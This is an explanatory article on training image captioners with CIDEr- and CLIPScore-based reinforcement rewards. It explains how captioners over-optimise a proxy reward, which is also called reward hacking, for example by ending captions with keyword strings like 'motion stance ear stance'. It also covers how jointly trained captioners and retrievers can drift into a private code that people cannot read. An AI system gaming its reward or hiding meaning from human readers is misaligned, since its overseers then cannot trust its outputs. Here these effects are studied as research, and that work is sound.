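# Training Image Captioners with CLIP-Based Rewards, and the Risk of Reward Over-Optimisation

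## How are captions written and scored by machines?

Image captioning is describing a picture in ordinary language. Search engines can index pictures by these descriptions, and screen readers can read them aloud to people who cannot see the pictures. A captioner is a language model that writes such descriptions. Researchers have mostly trained captioners to imitate human-written captions. Since about 2022, several groups have added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which CLIP, a pair of neural networks, scores how well each caption matches its image, and training makes high-scoring captions more likely. This training makes captions more specific, but too much of it turns them into strings of keywords that CLIP scores highly and people would not want to read.

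### Captioners and teacher forcing

A captioner has a visual encoder, which turns the image into vectors, and a language model, which turns those vectors into words. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) traces how both parts changed from convolutional and recurrent networks to transformers. Large multimodal language models now do captioning as one task among many. In all these systems, the language model uses the image and the caption so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token is usually a word or part of a word. The program picks a token, adds it to the caption and repeats until it picks an end marker.

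A captioning model can choose its words in several ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word each time. Beam search keeps a few partial captions at each step and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same image can get a different caption on each run.

Most of the experiments use the COCO dataset. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, used photographs of everyday scenes from Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe them. The public part has 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images, each with five of these human-written captions, called reference captions. Workers were told to describe the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, avoid giving people proper names and write at least eight words. A typical caption is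 "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building". According to the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021), most papers use the split proposed by Karpathy and colleagues, which has 113,287 images for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing.

The standard way to train on such data is teacher forcing. The captioner receives the image and the first few words of a reference caption, and training raises the probability it gives to the next word of that caption. For a reference caption $w^*_1,\dots,w^*_T$ of image $I$, the loss is

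$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w^*_t \mid w^*_1,\dots,w^*_{t-1}, I)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the captioner's weights. A probability of 0.5 on the right word adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. Every term is a smooth function of the weights, so ordinary gradient descent works.

This training method works, but *Distinctive Image Captioning* (Chaffin, Kijak and Claveau, 2024) describes some known defects. During training the captioner continues from correct words, while in use it continues from its own, so its errors accumulate. This is called exposure bias. The loss also treats one wording as the only right answer. If the reference begins "a large bus" and the captioner puts its probability on "a red bus", the loss goes up even if the bus is red. Finally, the loss is a sum over individual words, whereas a reader judges the whole sentence.

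### Scores that compare a caption with reference captions

An obvious response to the last defect is to train on a score for the whole caption. The older scores compare the caption only with the references, not with the image. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on the share of the caption's word sequences, one to four words long, that also occur in the references, with a penalty for captions that are too short. CIDEr also rewards shared word sequences, but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset.

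Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, built that score to measure consensus, meaning how close a caption comes to what most people would write about the image. Each word sequence gets a weight with two factors. One is how often the sequence occurs in the sentence. The other is the logarithm of the number of images in the dataset divided by the number whose references contain the sequence. A phrase that turns up for one image in ten gets a second factor of 2.3, and a phrase that turns up for one in ten thousand gets 9.2. The weights for all sequences of length $n$ form a vector $g^n$, and the score compares the vector of the candidate $c$ with those of the $m$ references $s_j$ by cosine similarity:

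$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The final score averages this over phrase lengths of one to four words. "A man" adds little to the score, while "fire hydrant" adds a lot if the annotators also wrote it.

Vedantam and colleagues expected people to train models to maximise their score, and worried about it. The basic version sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated a few safe words, so they published a variant, CIDEr-D, that penalises captions whose length differs from the references and stops counting a word sequence once it has occurred as often as in the reference. Chen and colleagues adopted CIDEr-D for COCO's evaluation server and defined gaming as what happens when a sentence that people judge to be poor tends to score highly on an automatic metric.

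### Training on a score for the whole caption

Neither BLEU nor CIDEr can simply replace the teacher-forcing loss, because gradient descent requires the derivative of the score with respect to each weight. A slight change in the weights shifts the word probabilities slightly, but the caption, and therefore its score, stays the same until one word changes to another. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the score jumps. Using a neural network as the scorer does not solve this problem. Its output may be a smooth function of its internal vectors, but gradients still cannot flow back to the captioner through the choice of a discrete word.

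REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, gets round this by optimising the *expected* score over all the captions that the captioner might write. The expectation is smooth, because the probabilities are. Write $r(w)$ for the reward of caption $w$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_w p_\theta(w)\, r(w) = \sum_w p_\theta(w)\, r(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)$$

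The right-hand side is an average over captions drawn from the captioner, so we can estimate it by sampling a caption, computing its reward, and multiplying the reward by the gradient of the caption's log-probability. The reward does not need to be differentiable, so any program that returns a number can supply it. In effect, the captioner trains on its own caption as if it were a reference caption, weighted by the reward.

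The estimate is correct on average and very noisy. Suppose that all rewards are positive, as they nearly always are with the scores in use here. Then every sampled caption becomes more likely, good or bad, and only the small differences between the pushes carry information. The cure is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the average untouched as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled caption, because

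$$\sum_w p_\theta(w)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_w p_\theta(w) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

What remains is to choose a good baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used the reward of the caption that the same captioner produces by greedy decoding. With $w^s$ for the sampled caption and $\hat w$ for the greedy one, the step that raises the expected reward is

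$$\big(r(w^s) - r(\hat w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s)$$

Training makes a sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the greedy caption and less likely if it scores lower. The greedy caption's score is the baseline, and computing it takes one extra pass through the captioner but no second network to predict rewards. The baseline rises as the captioner improves, so a caption that was reinforced early in training may not be reinforced later.

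Teacher forcing comes before reinforcement learning because a captioner with random weights would produce noise, and hardly any of its samples would be worth reinforcing. With CIDEr-D as the reward, Rennie and colleagues raised the CIDEr of a simple captioner from 90.9 after teacher forcing (94.0 with beam search) to 106.3. (Papers usually print CIDEr multiplied by 100.) BLEU-4, which was not the reward, also rose, from 28.6 to 31.9. Their best system reached a CIDEr of 114.7 on COCO's evaluation server.

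That last number is somewhat suspect. When Chen and colleagues used CIDEr to score an additional human caption for each test image, the human captions got 85.4 against five references and 91.0 against forty. A captioner trained on CIDEr had scored higher than people, which is probably better evidence of CIDEr's limits than of the captioner's quality. CIDEr measures typicality, and Vedantam and colleagues noted when they introduced it that the descriptions people like best are often not the most typical ones.

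Two later papers replace the random sample with captions from beam search. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) uses a single beam-search caption and keeps the greedy caption as the baseline. It trains this way for 25 passes through the data, after 15 passes of teacher forcing. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) uses the several captions that the search returns, with their mean reward as the baseline. Because beam search is not a random draw, the argument above holds only approximately for both.

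### CLIP and CLIPScore

A reward that depends on the picture needs a model that relates pictures to text, and most of this work uses CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the web, using 500,000 search queries and keeping at most 20,000 pairs per query. They first tried to train a model to predict the words of each text, much as a captioner does, but it learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occurred, not their order. Learning became another four times more efficient when they replaced word prediction with the task of matching images to texts, which is how CLIP is trained.

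The matching task goes as follows. Take a batch of $N$ pairs. The image encoder turns each image into a vector $v_i$ and the text encoder turns each text into a vector $c_j$, all of length one. The cosine similarity of an image and a text is then the product $v_i\cdot c_j$. There are $N^2$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real, and training raises the similarity of the real ones relative to the rest. For images the loss is

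$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot c_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot c_j/\tau)}$$

which is small when each image gives most of its probability to its own text. A mirror-image loss $L_{\text{text}}$ has each text pick out its own image, and CLIP minimises the average of the two. The temperature $\tau$ is a number that training adjusts along with the weights. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each text competes with 32,767 others, and each batch holds about a billion pairings. The task asks which text belongs to which image. It never asks whether a text is well written.

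Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this model into a score for captions. Put the image and the caption through the two encoders, take the cosine, set it to zero if it is negative, and multiply by 2.5:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

A cosine of 0.30 gives a CLIPScore of 0.75, and the calculation uses no reference caption. An earlier attempt to score captions without references, VIFIDEL, relied on a list of objects detected in the image, but it generally agreed with human ratings less well than scores that use references. CLIPScore agreed with human ratings much better than VIFIDEL did, and better than CIDEr on several standard tests. A single consumer graphics card could score about 4,000 captions a minute. Hessel and colleagues suggested trying CLIPScore as a reward for reinforcement learning, and *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and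 Zerva, 2026) lists several later CLIP-based scores that it inspired. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, which is plenty for a COCO caption but too few for a long paragraph.

The factor of 2.5 makes the scores easier to read. In theory a cosine can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative one, and their values ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to about 0 to 1 without changing any ranking, though a score can exceed 1 if the cosine is above 0.4. The factor suits only the version of CLIP they used, ViT-B/32. Other versions have different ranges, so CLIPScores from different versions are not comparable.

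Because the range is so narrow, small differences matter a lot. Suppose the sampled caption has a cosine of 0.30 and the greedy caption 0.28. Their CLIPScores are 0.75 and 0.70, so the self-critical gradient gets a weight of only 0.05. But the same gap has a large effect inside CLIP. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor $1/\tau$ at 100, and at that cap a cosine advantage of 0.02 makes one text about seven times as probable as the other as the match for the image. An error of only one or two hundredths in CLIP's cosine can also decide which of two captions training favours.

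Where references exist, RefCLIPScore uses them too. It is the harmonic mean of the CLIPScore and the caption's highest cosine similarity, in CLIP's text encoder, to any of the references $R$:

$$\text{RefCLIPScore} = \text{H-Mean}\Big(\text{CLIPScore}(c,v),\ \max\big(\max_{r\in R}\cos(c,r),\,0\big)\Big)$$

A caption with a CLIPScore of 0.75 and a best reference similarity of 0.85 has a RefCLIPScore of 0.80. RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of the two values, which stays close to the lower one, so a caption needs to do well on both. Published values do not always follow this formula. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* reports RefCLIPScores between 1.12 and 1.17 alongside CLIPScores of at most 0.86, for which the formula gives at most about 0.92. Those figures presumably use a different scaling, so they are safe to compare only with one another.

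A high CLIPScore shows that a caption fits its image, but not that it fits that image better than it fits others. The usual measure of that is recall at $k$ (R@k). Each caption is used as a search query to rank a pool of images by similarity, and R@k is the percentage of captions for which the right image is among the first $k$. With a pool of 5,000 images, random guessing gives an R@1 of 0.02%, while the first human caption of each COCO test image scores 29.5% when CLIP is the retriever. A miss does not mean the caption is wrong, since *Uncertainty-based Cross-Modal Retrieval with Probabilistic Representations* (2022) points out that COCO contains many plausible matches that nobody has labelled as matches. A more serious worry is that the retriever is often CLIP, so if CLIP also supplied the reward, a gain in recall may partly reflect text that suits CLIP's errors.

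CIDEr, CLIPScore and recall are all proxies for what a reader would think of the caption. Reward over-optimisation is training that keeps raising a proxy score after the quality it stands for has begun to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way and notes that it is also commonly called reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the pattern in text-only language models, using a large reward model in place of human judges. The large model's score first rose along with the proxy, then fell while the proxy kept rising.

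## Why do captioners trained on human captions turn generic?

A generic caption is correct but would fit many images equally well. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto, 2023) gives an example with four COCO photographs of boats, including a black and white picture of a pier, a night scene, and a row of small boats tied to a dock. A high-scoring captioner wrote "a group of boats sitting in the water" for all four. It had learned from human captions by teacher forcing, then from self-critical training with CIDEr as the reward, and both stages contribute to the problem.

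### Why the common phrase wins

Teacher forcing's loss is lowest when the captioner's probabilities match how often annotators use each word, so it does not by itself favour common words. The bias appears when decoding turns those probabilities into a single caption. Suppose 30% of annotators continue "boats" with "in the water", and the other 70% split evenly among ten more specific phrases, such as "docked at a pier". A perfectly trained captioner gives "in the water" a probability of 0.30 and each of the others 0.07. Greedy decoding then produces "in the water" every time, although most annotators wrote something more specific. Beam search has much the same bias because it also looks for the most probable caption.

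Dai and Lin (2017), in *Contrastive Learning for Image Captioning*, pointed out that the loss raises the probability of each image's own captions, regardless of whether those captions would be just as probable for a different image. They generated captions for 5,000 COCO images and, for each caption, ranked all the images by the probability the captioner gave that caption. NeuralTalk2 ranked the right image first for 0.02% of its captions, which is what random guessing would achieve. A stronger captioner did so for 0.10%, though a captioner's probabilities are presumably poorly suited to image search.

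CIDEr looks like a cure, since it gives rare phrases more weight. But it also averages over the references, and that average favours whatever the annotators have in common. Take an image for which all five annotators mention boats and each adds a different detail, one of them "docked". Count single words only, and ignore words like "a", whose weight is close to zero. Suppose that "boats" occurs in the references of one image in 50, which gives it a weight of ln 50 = 3.9, and each detail in those of one image in 2,000, which gives it 7.6. The scores are then

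$$\text{boats: } \frac{3.9}{\sqrt{3.9^2+7.6^2}} = 0.46 \qquad \text{boats docked: } \frac{1}{5}\left(1+4\cdot\frac{3.9^2}{3.9^2+7.6^2}\right) = 0.37$$

The safe caption scores higher, even though "docked" is correct and one annotator used it. The large weight of "docked" lowers the longer caption's score, because a rare word that four references lack turns the caption's vector away from theirs. The captioner also cannot predict which details the annotators picked. If none of them had written "docked", the longer caption would score 0.21, so at even odds between the two cases its expected score is 0.29. The longer caption beats the safe one only if at least two of the five annotators mention the detail, in which case it scores 0.53.

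Human captions do not have to be generic. When Vedantam and colleagues collected captions for their test sets, they asked workers for descriptions that others were also likely to give and that would help people recognise the image among similar ones. CIDEr measures only how well a caption meets the first request.

### Reinforcement learning shrinks the vocabulary

Training on CIDEr adds a problem that has nothing to do with CIDEr's formula. Honda and colleagues traced it to sampling. Only sampled captions get a reward, so a word that the captioner never samples is never reinforced, however well it would have scored. The expected update makes this clear. Let $z_w$ be the captioner's raw score for word $w$, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Then

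$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z_w} = p(w)\,\big(r(w)-\bar r\big)$$

where $r(w)$ is the expected reward of captions that continue with $w$, and $\bar r$ is the average over all words. The update is proportional to the word's current probability. A word with probability 0.001 that would beat the average reward by 0.5 gets a push of 0.0005. A word with probability 0.5 that beats it by only 0.05 gets a push of 0.025, which is fifty times larger. Captioners already concentrate their probability on frequent words after teacher forcing, and reinforcement learning concentrates it further.

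Honda and colleagues measured the effect on COCO's test images, using captioners with a vocabulary of 9,487 words. Att2in, one of the smaller captioners, used 689 of those words after teacher forcing alone and 445 after training on CIDEr. Its R@1, measured with an older retrieval model rather than CLIP, fell from 19.0 to 16.3. The table gives the results for their strongest captioner, a transformer, together with the remedies they tried.

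| Training | Distinct words used | R@1 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 935 | 26.5 | 112.2 |
| Self-critical training on CIDEr | 753 | 26.6 | 127.7 |
| The same, then simple fine-tuning | 1,458 | 30.6 | 118.7 |
| The same, then weighted fine-tuning | 1,776 | 32.5 | 103.1 |
| Weighted fine-tuning, with both models used for decoding | 1,964 | 33.5 | 107.2 |

The remedy has two versions, each of which takes about ten minutes on a single graphics card. Simple fine-tuning freezes all of the finished captioner except the last layer, which turns internal vectors into word scores, and trains that layer for one more pass over the human captions with teacher forcing. Weighted fine-tuning adds a frozen copy of the captioner and applies the loss to the product of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. If the copy already gives the right word a high probability, the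 product does too, and the layer learns little. But if the right word is "docked" and the copy gives it almost no probability, the layer has to raise its own probability a lot to compensate.

Weighted fine-tuning lowered CIDEr by 25 points, but human raters scored its captions about the same as the original captioner's for correctness (4.45 against 4.42 out of 5) and fluency (4.84 against 4.83). They also rated the new captions more distinctive, at 3.34 against a fixed 3.00 for the original. This comparison covered only 50 images, with five raters per image, but human captions got a CIDEr of only 88.4 in the same experiment, so the lost CIDEr points are probably a poor indicator of quality.

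The fine-tuning doesn't reward distinctiveness, so the gain in recall is good evidence that the small vocabulary was limiting these captioners. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because training on CIDEr shrank the transformer's vocabulary by a fifth without changing its R@1. The general problem also persists in newer models. *CaptionSmiths* (2025) found that its baseline captioners still wrote generic captions close to the average of their training data.

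### Rewards from image retrieval before CLIP

The first attempts to fix generic captions, in 2017 and 2018, targeted distinctiveness directly. Their designs stayed relevant longer than their absolute scores, which are now only of historical interest because the captioners were recurrent networks and the retrievers that scored them were trained only on COCO captions.

Dai and Lin trained a captioner without reinforcement learning, by comparing it with a frozen copy of itself. The captioner learned to give a human caption a higher probability than the copy did for the right image, and a lower one for a wrong image. This raised CIDEr from 104.2 to 114.2 on their validation images. When they trained it only to lower the probability of mismatched captions, CIDEr fell to 60.3. The full method raised the share of captions whose own image ranked first only from 0.10% to 0.32%.

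Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, put retrieval into the reward. Their retriever worked much like a small CLIP and gave each pair a cosine similarity $s(I,c)$. For a sampled caption $c$ of image $I$, the retrieval loss is

$$L(c,I) = \max_{c'}\big[\alpha + s(I,c') - s(I,c)\big]_+ + \max_{I'}\big[\alpha + s(I',c) - s(I,c)\big]_+$$

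where $[x]_+$ means that negative values count as zero, $c'$ and $I'$ range over the other captions and images in a batch of 128, and the margin $\alpha$ is 0.2. Only the closest rival matters. If the caption has a similarity of 0.60 with its own image and 0.50 with the nearest other image, the second term is 0.10, and it disappears once the lead reaches 0.20. The reward is

$$r(c) = \text{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda L(c,I)$$

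and training is self-critical. CIDEr is there because the retrieval loss does not directly penalise bad English. Luo and colleagues also tried combining the retrieval loss with teacher forcing, but small values of $\lambda$ had little effect and larger ones abruptly made the captions less fluent.

Luo and colleagues tested the captions on 1,000 pairs of similar images. The retriever and five human workers had to pick the image that the caption described. The researchers then repeated the retriever's test with a second retriever, which had the same architecture but was trained separately and was not used in the reward.

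| Captions | Retriever used in training | Second retriever | At least 4 of 5 people correct | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr reward only | 68.2% | 65.1% | 56.0% | 126.0 |
| With retrieval loss, λ = 1 | 72.6% | 70.7% | 61.7% | 127.7 |
| With retrieval loss, λ = 10 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 64.6% | 114.3 |
| Written by people | 74.3% | 74.1% | 82.4% | – |

A captioner can also raise its reward with wordings that the training retriever happens to score wrongly, and the second retriever helps check for this. From the first row to the third, accuracy rose by 12 points with the training retriever and by 14 with the second. If the captioner had relied on such wordings, the gain should have been smaller with the second retriever, which has different quirks. People also did better, which is even stronger evidence against this explanation.

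The last row is less reassuring because the retrievers' results differ from people's. Both retrievers matched the captions from λ = 10 more accurately than human captions, while people did much better with the human captions. (Guessing would score 50% for a retriever and 19% for people, so only the order of the rows can be compared.) Two models with the same architecture and image features are likely to share many errors, which this kind of check cannot reveal. Some captions at λ = 10 were also visibly odd, such as "a blue and blue airplane sitting on a tarmac with a plane".

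Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Show, Tell and Discriminate*, developed a similar reward at the same time. Their loss has only the second of the two terms above, which requires the caption to match its own image better than it matches any other image in the batch. They subtracted this loss from CIDEr with a weight of 1, since a weight of 4 gave a lower CIDEr score.

Because the retrieval loss needs no reference captions, Liu and colleagues could also train on images that nobody had described, which made up half of each batch. They wanted these images to resemble the described ones, but a caption often correctly described its closest matches, so they drew from the images ranked 100th to 1,000th by similarity. CIDEr rose from 112.7 to 114.6 with the retrieval reward alone and to 117.1 with the extra images. The share of captions that did not occur in the training data rose from 51% to 62%.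 R@1 rose from 27.5 to 33.0, but the same retriever supplied the reward and measured the result, so this is weaker evidence than Luo and colleagues' check.

### Private codes between captioner and retriever

Both groups froze the retriever while the captioner trained. Training the two together could improve the retriever as well, but Vered, Oren and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative image captioning*, warned that it can produce a "secret language". The shared loss depends only on whether the retriever finds the right image, so it doesn't tie words to their English meanings. If the captioner starts to write "field" for giraffes near a tree, and the retriever learns to look for giraffes when it receives "field", the loss goes down.

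Researchers have observed this in simpler settings. In a toy game from *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), one network names the properties of an object and another reconstructs it. After joint training, the second network reconstructed some objects correctly from messages that were wrong. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) shows that even fluent and accurate captions can carry a code. The speaker could only choose among correct captions of the target image, yet the jointly trained listener identified the target significantly better than people did. One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both images, so a person could only guess.

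Vered and colleagues kept a CIDEr term in the loss to stop the language from drifting, and their captions stayed readable. Still, a retriever can raise recall by adapting to the captions. When they froze the captioner of Luo and colleagues and trained only the retriever on its output, R@1 rose from 27.7 to 32.6 with the same captions. Joint training with their best method reached an R@1 of 38.1, compared with 16.1 for Luo and colleagues' method at the same CIDEr. But when people had to choose between two similar images, the majority was right for 75% of the new captions and 72% of the old ones. With 300 images, that difference could easily be chance.

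Freezing the retriever removes the easiest way for it and the captioner to develop a private code. A frozen retriever has learned from human captions to associate "field" with fields, and this association stays fixed as the captioner trains, so a captioner that uses the word for giraffes loses reward. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) says that a fixed listener largely prevents this kind of drift, but that a speaker can still learn to exploit statistical anomalies in the listener's behaviour.

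The drift is then one-sided, because the captioner adapts to the retriever's errors and the retriever never corrects them. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) found that speakers exploited overconfident listeners and picked up conventions that failed with other listeners. Training against several listeners at once avoided this. In *Goal-Driven Text Descriptions for Images*, Luo (2021) trained a model to write phrases that pick out one object in a picture, and always used human phrases for a minimum share of the training. Luo expected that a model guided only by a comprehension network would do well on that network but produce phrases people could no longer understand.

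## What happened when CLIP's score became the reward?

Luo et al. and Liu et al. included CIDEr in their rewards, which kept the captions grammatical but also close to what annotators usually write. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), Jaemin Cho et al. instead took a captioner that had finished teacher forcing and trained it further with CLIPScore as the only reward. CLIP could then find the right image from the caption about twice as often, but the captions were no longer proper sentences.

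### One training step

The captioner uses a convolutional network from CLIP to turn the image into features and a transformer, with six encoder and six decoder layers, to turn those features into words. It went through COCO's training images 15 times with teacher forcing and 25 times with the reward. All of this took less than a day on eight graphics cards. With the CLIP reward, the update for one image goes like this:

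1. The captioner writes two captions, one by greedy decoding and one by beam search, which keeps five partial captions at each step.
2. CLIP turns the image and both captions into vectors. Suppose the beam-search caption has a cosine of 0.32 with the image and the greedy caption has 0.30. Their CLIPScores are then 0.80 and 0.75.
3. The greedy caption's score is the baseline. Subtracting it leaves the beam-search caption with an advantage of +0.05.
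4. The captioner's weights move in the direction that makes the beam-search caption more probable, in proportion to the advantage.

This is Rennie and colleagues' self-critical step with a beam-search caption in place of the random sample. If both methods return the same caption, the difference is zero and the captioner learns nothing from that image.

The log-probability of a caption is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so every word gets the same weight of 0.05. If "terminal window" raised the score and a stray "motion" at the end made no difference, training still makes "motion" more probable in that position. Self-critical training on CIDEr also weights all words equally, but a stray word usually lowers the CIDEr score because the references do not contain it. CLIPScore does not use references, so it lacks this check, and the reward has no term that keeps the captioner close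 to the language it learned from people.

### Recall doubled and CIDEr collapsed

Cho and colleagues used COCO's test images to compare five ways of training the same captioner. The last adds a grammar score, explained below. Each row shows a single run, though the researchers had seen little variation between runs in early experiments.

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | CLIPScore | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
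| Teacher forcing only | 110.3 | 32.5 | 0.758 | 21.8 |
| CIDEr reward | 124.9 | 38.2 | 0.759 | 20.9 |
| CLIPScore reward | 11.2 | 6.2 | 0.860 | 42.5 |
| CIDEr + CLIPScore | 124.6 | 37.7 | 0.772 | 24.4 |
| CLIPScore + grammar | 71.0 | 16.9 | 0.793 | 35.8 |
| Human captions | – | – | – | 29.5 |

Training on CIDEr left CLIPScore unchanged and slightly lowered R@1, so these captions were no more distinctive than those from teacher forcing. Training on CLIPScore doubled R@1 but cut CIDEr by nine tenths.

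Over 25 passes through the data, CLIPScore rose from 0.758 to 0.860. Dividing by 2.5 gives the change in cosine, a rise of 0.04 from about 0.30 to 0.34. That is a large difference within CLIP, because when its scaling factor is at the cap, a caption with a cosine 0.04 higher than another's is about 60 times as probable as the match for the image.

Some of what produced the gain is visible in the captions. For a photograph of an airport, the captioner trained on CIDEr wrote "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The one trained on CLIPScore began with "several rows of planes parked outside a terminal window area" and went on to "fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Its caption for a picture of a dog with a plate of food included "macaroni and macaroni plate with pasta and pasta". Cho and colleagues print seven such captions, and all seven end in some mixture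 of the words "motion", "stance" and "position". Two of them, one of elephants by a tree and one of a man cycling past a train, end with the same four words, "motion stance ear stance".

The same few words end the captions of very different images, so these endings are a poor explanation for the gain in recall. The retriever ranks images by their similarity to a given caption, and an ending that raised that similarity equally for every image would leave the ranking unchanged. Most of the gain presumably came from details that differ from image to image, such as the fog and the terminal window. But CLIPScore compares a caption only with its own image, so anything that raises the cosine similarity earns reward, even if it would do the same for every other image.

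The results with the grammar score fit this interpretation. That run kept about two thirds of the R@1 gain over teacher forcing but only a third of the CLIPScore gain. Its captions no longer had the broken endings and kept most of the specific details.

Both captioners trained without CIDEr also beat the human captions on R@1. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the captions are distinctive, but the comparison is weakened because the same model probably supplied the reward and did the retrieval. Their retriever was CLIP ViT-B/32, the version that CLIPScore uses by default. Luo and colleagues had checked their captions with a second retriever and with people, and people did much better with human captions even when the retrievers did not. Cho and colleagues ran neither check. Their captions are very likely more distinctive than those from CIDEr training, but the table can't show that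 they are more distinctive than human ones.

Cho and colleagues point out that captions score badly on CIDEr when they include details the references lack, even if those details are right. For a street scene with cyclists, the captioner with the grammar score mentioned a blue sign that none of the five annotators had written about. Such details could account for much of the drop to 71.0, since human captions got only 85.4 against five references in Chen and colleagues' test, but they can't account for the score of 11.2. Sequences like "stance ear stance" lower CIDEr a great deal because they occur in hardly any reference.

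Adding CLIPScore to the CIDEr reward raised R@1 from 20.9 to 24.4 and lowered CIDEr by 0.3 points, with no sign of damage in the BLEU score. The gain in R@1 is a small part of what CLIPScore achieved alone, and it leaves R@1 below that of human captions. A likely reason is that the two scores have different scales. Without the usual multiplication by 100, two captions of the same image can easily differ by several tenths in CIDEr, while a difference of 0.05 in CLIPScore is already large. In a plain sum, CIDEr would therefore determine most of the updates.

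### Teaching the reward some grammar

CLIP learned to match texts with images and never had to model language, which is how Cho and colleagues explain the broken captions. Their remedy was to train CLIP's text encoder to tell good captions from damaged ones. The good examples are COCO's reference captions. A short program makes the damaged ones by applying one of five operations, picked at random, to a reference caption:

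- *Repeat* copies a run of one to three words and inserts it at one to three random places.
- *Remove* deletes a run of one to three words.
- *Insert* adds one to three random words from the vocabulary.
- *Swap* replaces up to three words with random ones.
- *Shuffle* puts all the words in random order.

A small classifier, which they call the grammar head, takes CLIP's vector for a caption $c$ and returns a probability $g(c)$ that the caption is grammatical. It is a perceptron with two layers. With $y = 1$ for a reference caption and $y = 0$ for a damaged one, its loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no question:

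$$L_{\text{grammar}} = -y\log g(c) - (1-y)\log\big(1-g(c)\big)$$

Training changes the text encoder along with the head, so that the caption's vector comes to carry more information about word order and repetition. The encoder could lose its connection with images in the process. To prevent that, Cho and colleagues added CLIP's original matching loss and kept the image encoder fixed. They then froze everything and trained the captioner as before, with the reward

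$$R(I,c) = 2\cdot\text{CLIPScore}(I,c) + g(c)$$

For example, a clean caption with a CLIPScore of 0.80 and a grammar probability $g$ of 0.95 would get a reward of 2.55, while a string of keywords with 0.86 and 0.10 would get 1.82. The full 0.102 that the first experiment added to CLIPScore would add only 0.204 to this reward, and a fall in $g$ from 0.95 to about 0.75 would cancel it. Once $g$ is close to 1, it has little room to rise, and the captioner can raise its reward only through CLIPScore.

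This worked well. CIDEr rose from 11.2 to 71.0, while R@1 fell only from 42.5 to 35.8. The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which is readable and mentions the wet ground that the CIDEr-trained captioner had left out. R@1 is also slightly better evidence here than in the first experiment, because the text encoder in the reward was no longer identical to the standard one, though the two are still closely related.

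The new captions have a different weakness, in that some phrases are grammatical enough but don't make sense. Planes are parked on a terminal, a single zebra is "standing together in the snowy ground", and a man riding past a train is "walking on a bike". The head was trained on random damage, but a captioner in training makes systematic errors. None of the five operations produces anything much like these phrases, so the head had little chance to learn to reject them. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) later reported repetitive captions in its own CLIPScore runs and used captions of that kind, rather than randomly damaged ones, to train a replacement reward model.

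Cho and colleagues write correctly that their method doesn't need reference captions to compute the reward, since neither CLIPScore nor $g$ uses them. But the captioner was first trained on reference captions with teacher forcing, and the head learned grammar from the same source. The method removes the comparison with a particular image's references, which had made captions generic.

### FineCapEval

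COCO's reference captions omit many of the details that a distinctive caption should have, so Cho and colleagues built FineCapEval, a test set with fuller captions. It has 1,000 images, half from COCO and half from Conceptual Captions, a dataset of web images. Five annotators described each image in one sentence of at least ten words that covered the background, the objects and the relations between them. They also listed the phrases for each of these three aspects. For example, one annotator listed "a blue car" as an object and "parked in the front yard" as the matching relation.

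CIDEr scores the whole sentence, and word recall scores the three aspects. Word recall is the average share of a phrase's words that occur in the caption. For example, a caption that mentions a car but not its colour contains two of the three words in "a blue car".

| Training | Whole sentence (CIDEr) | Background | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 13.5 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
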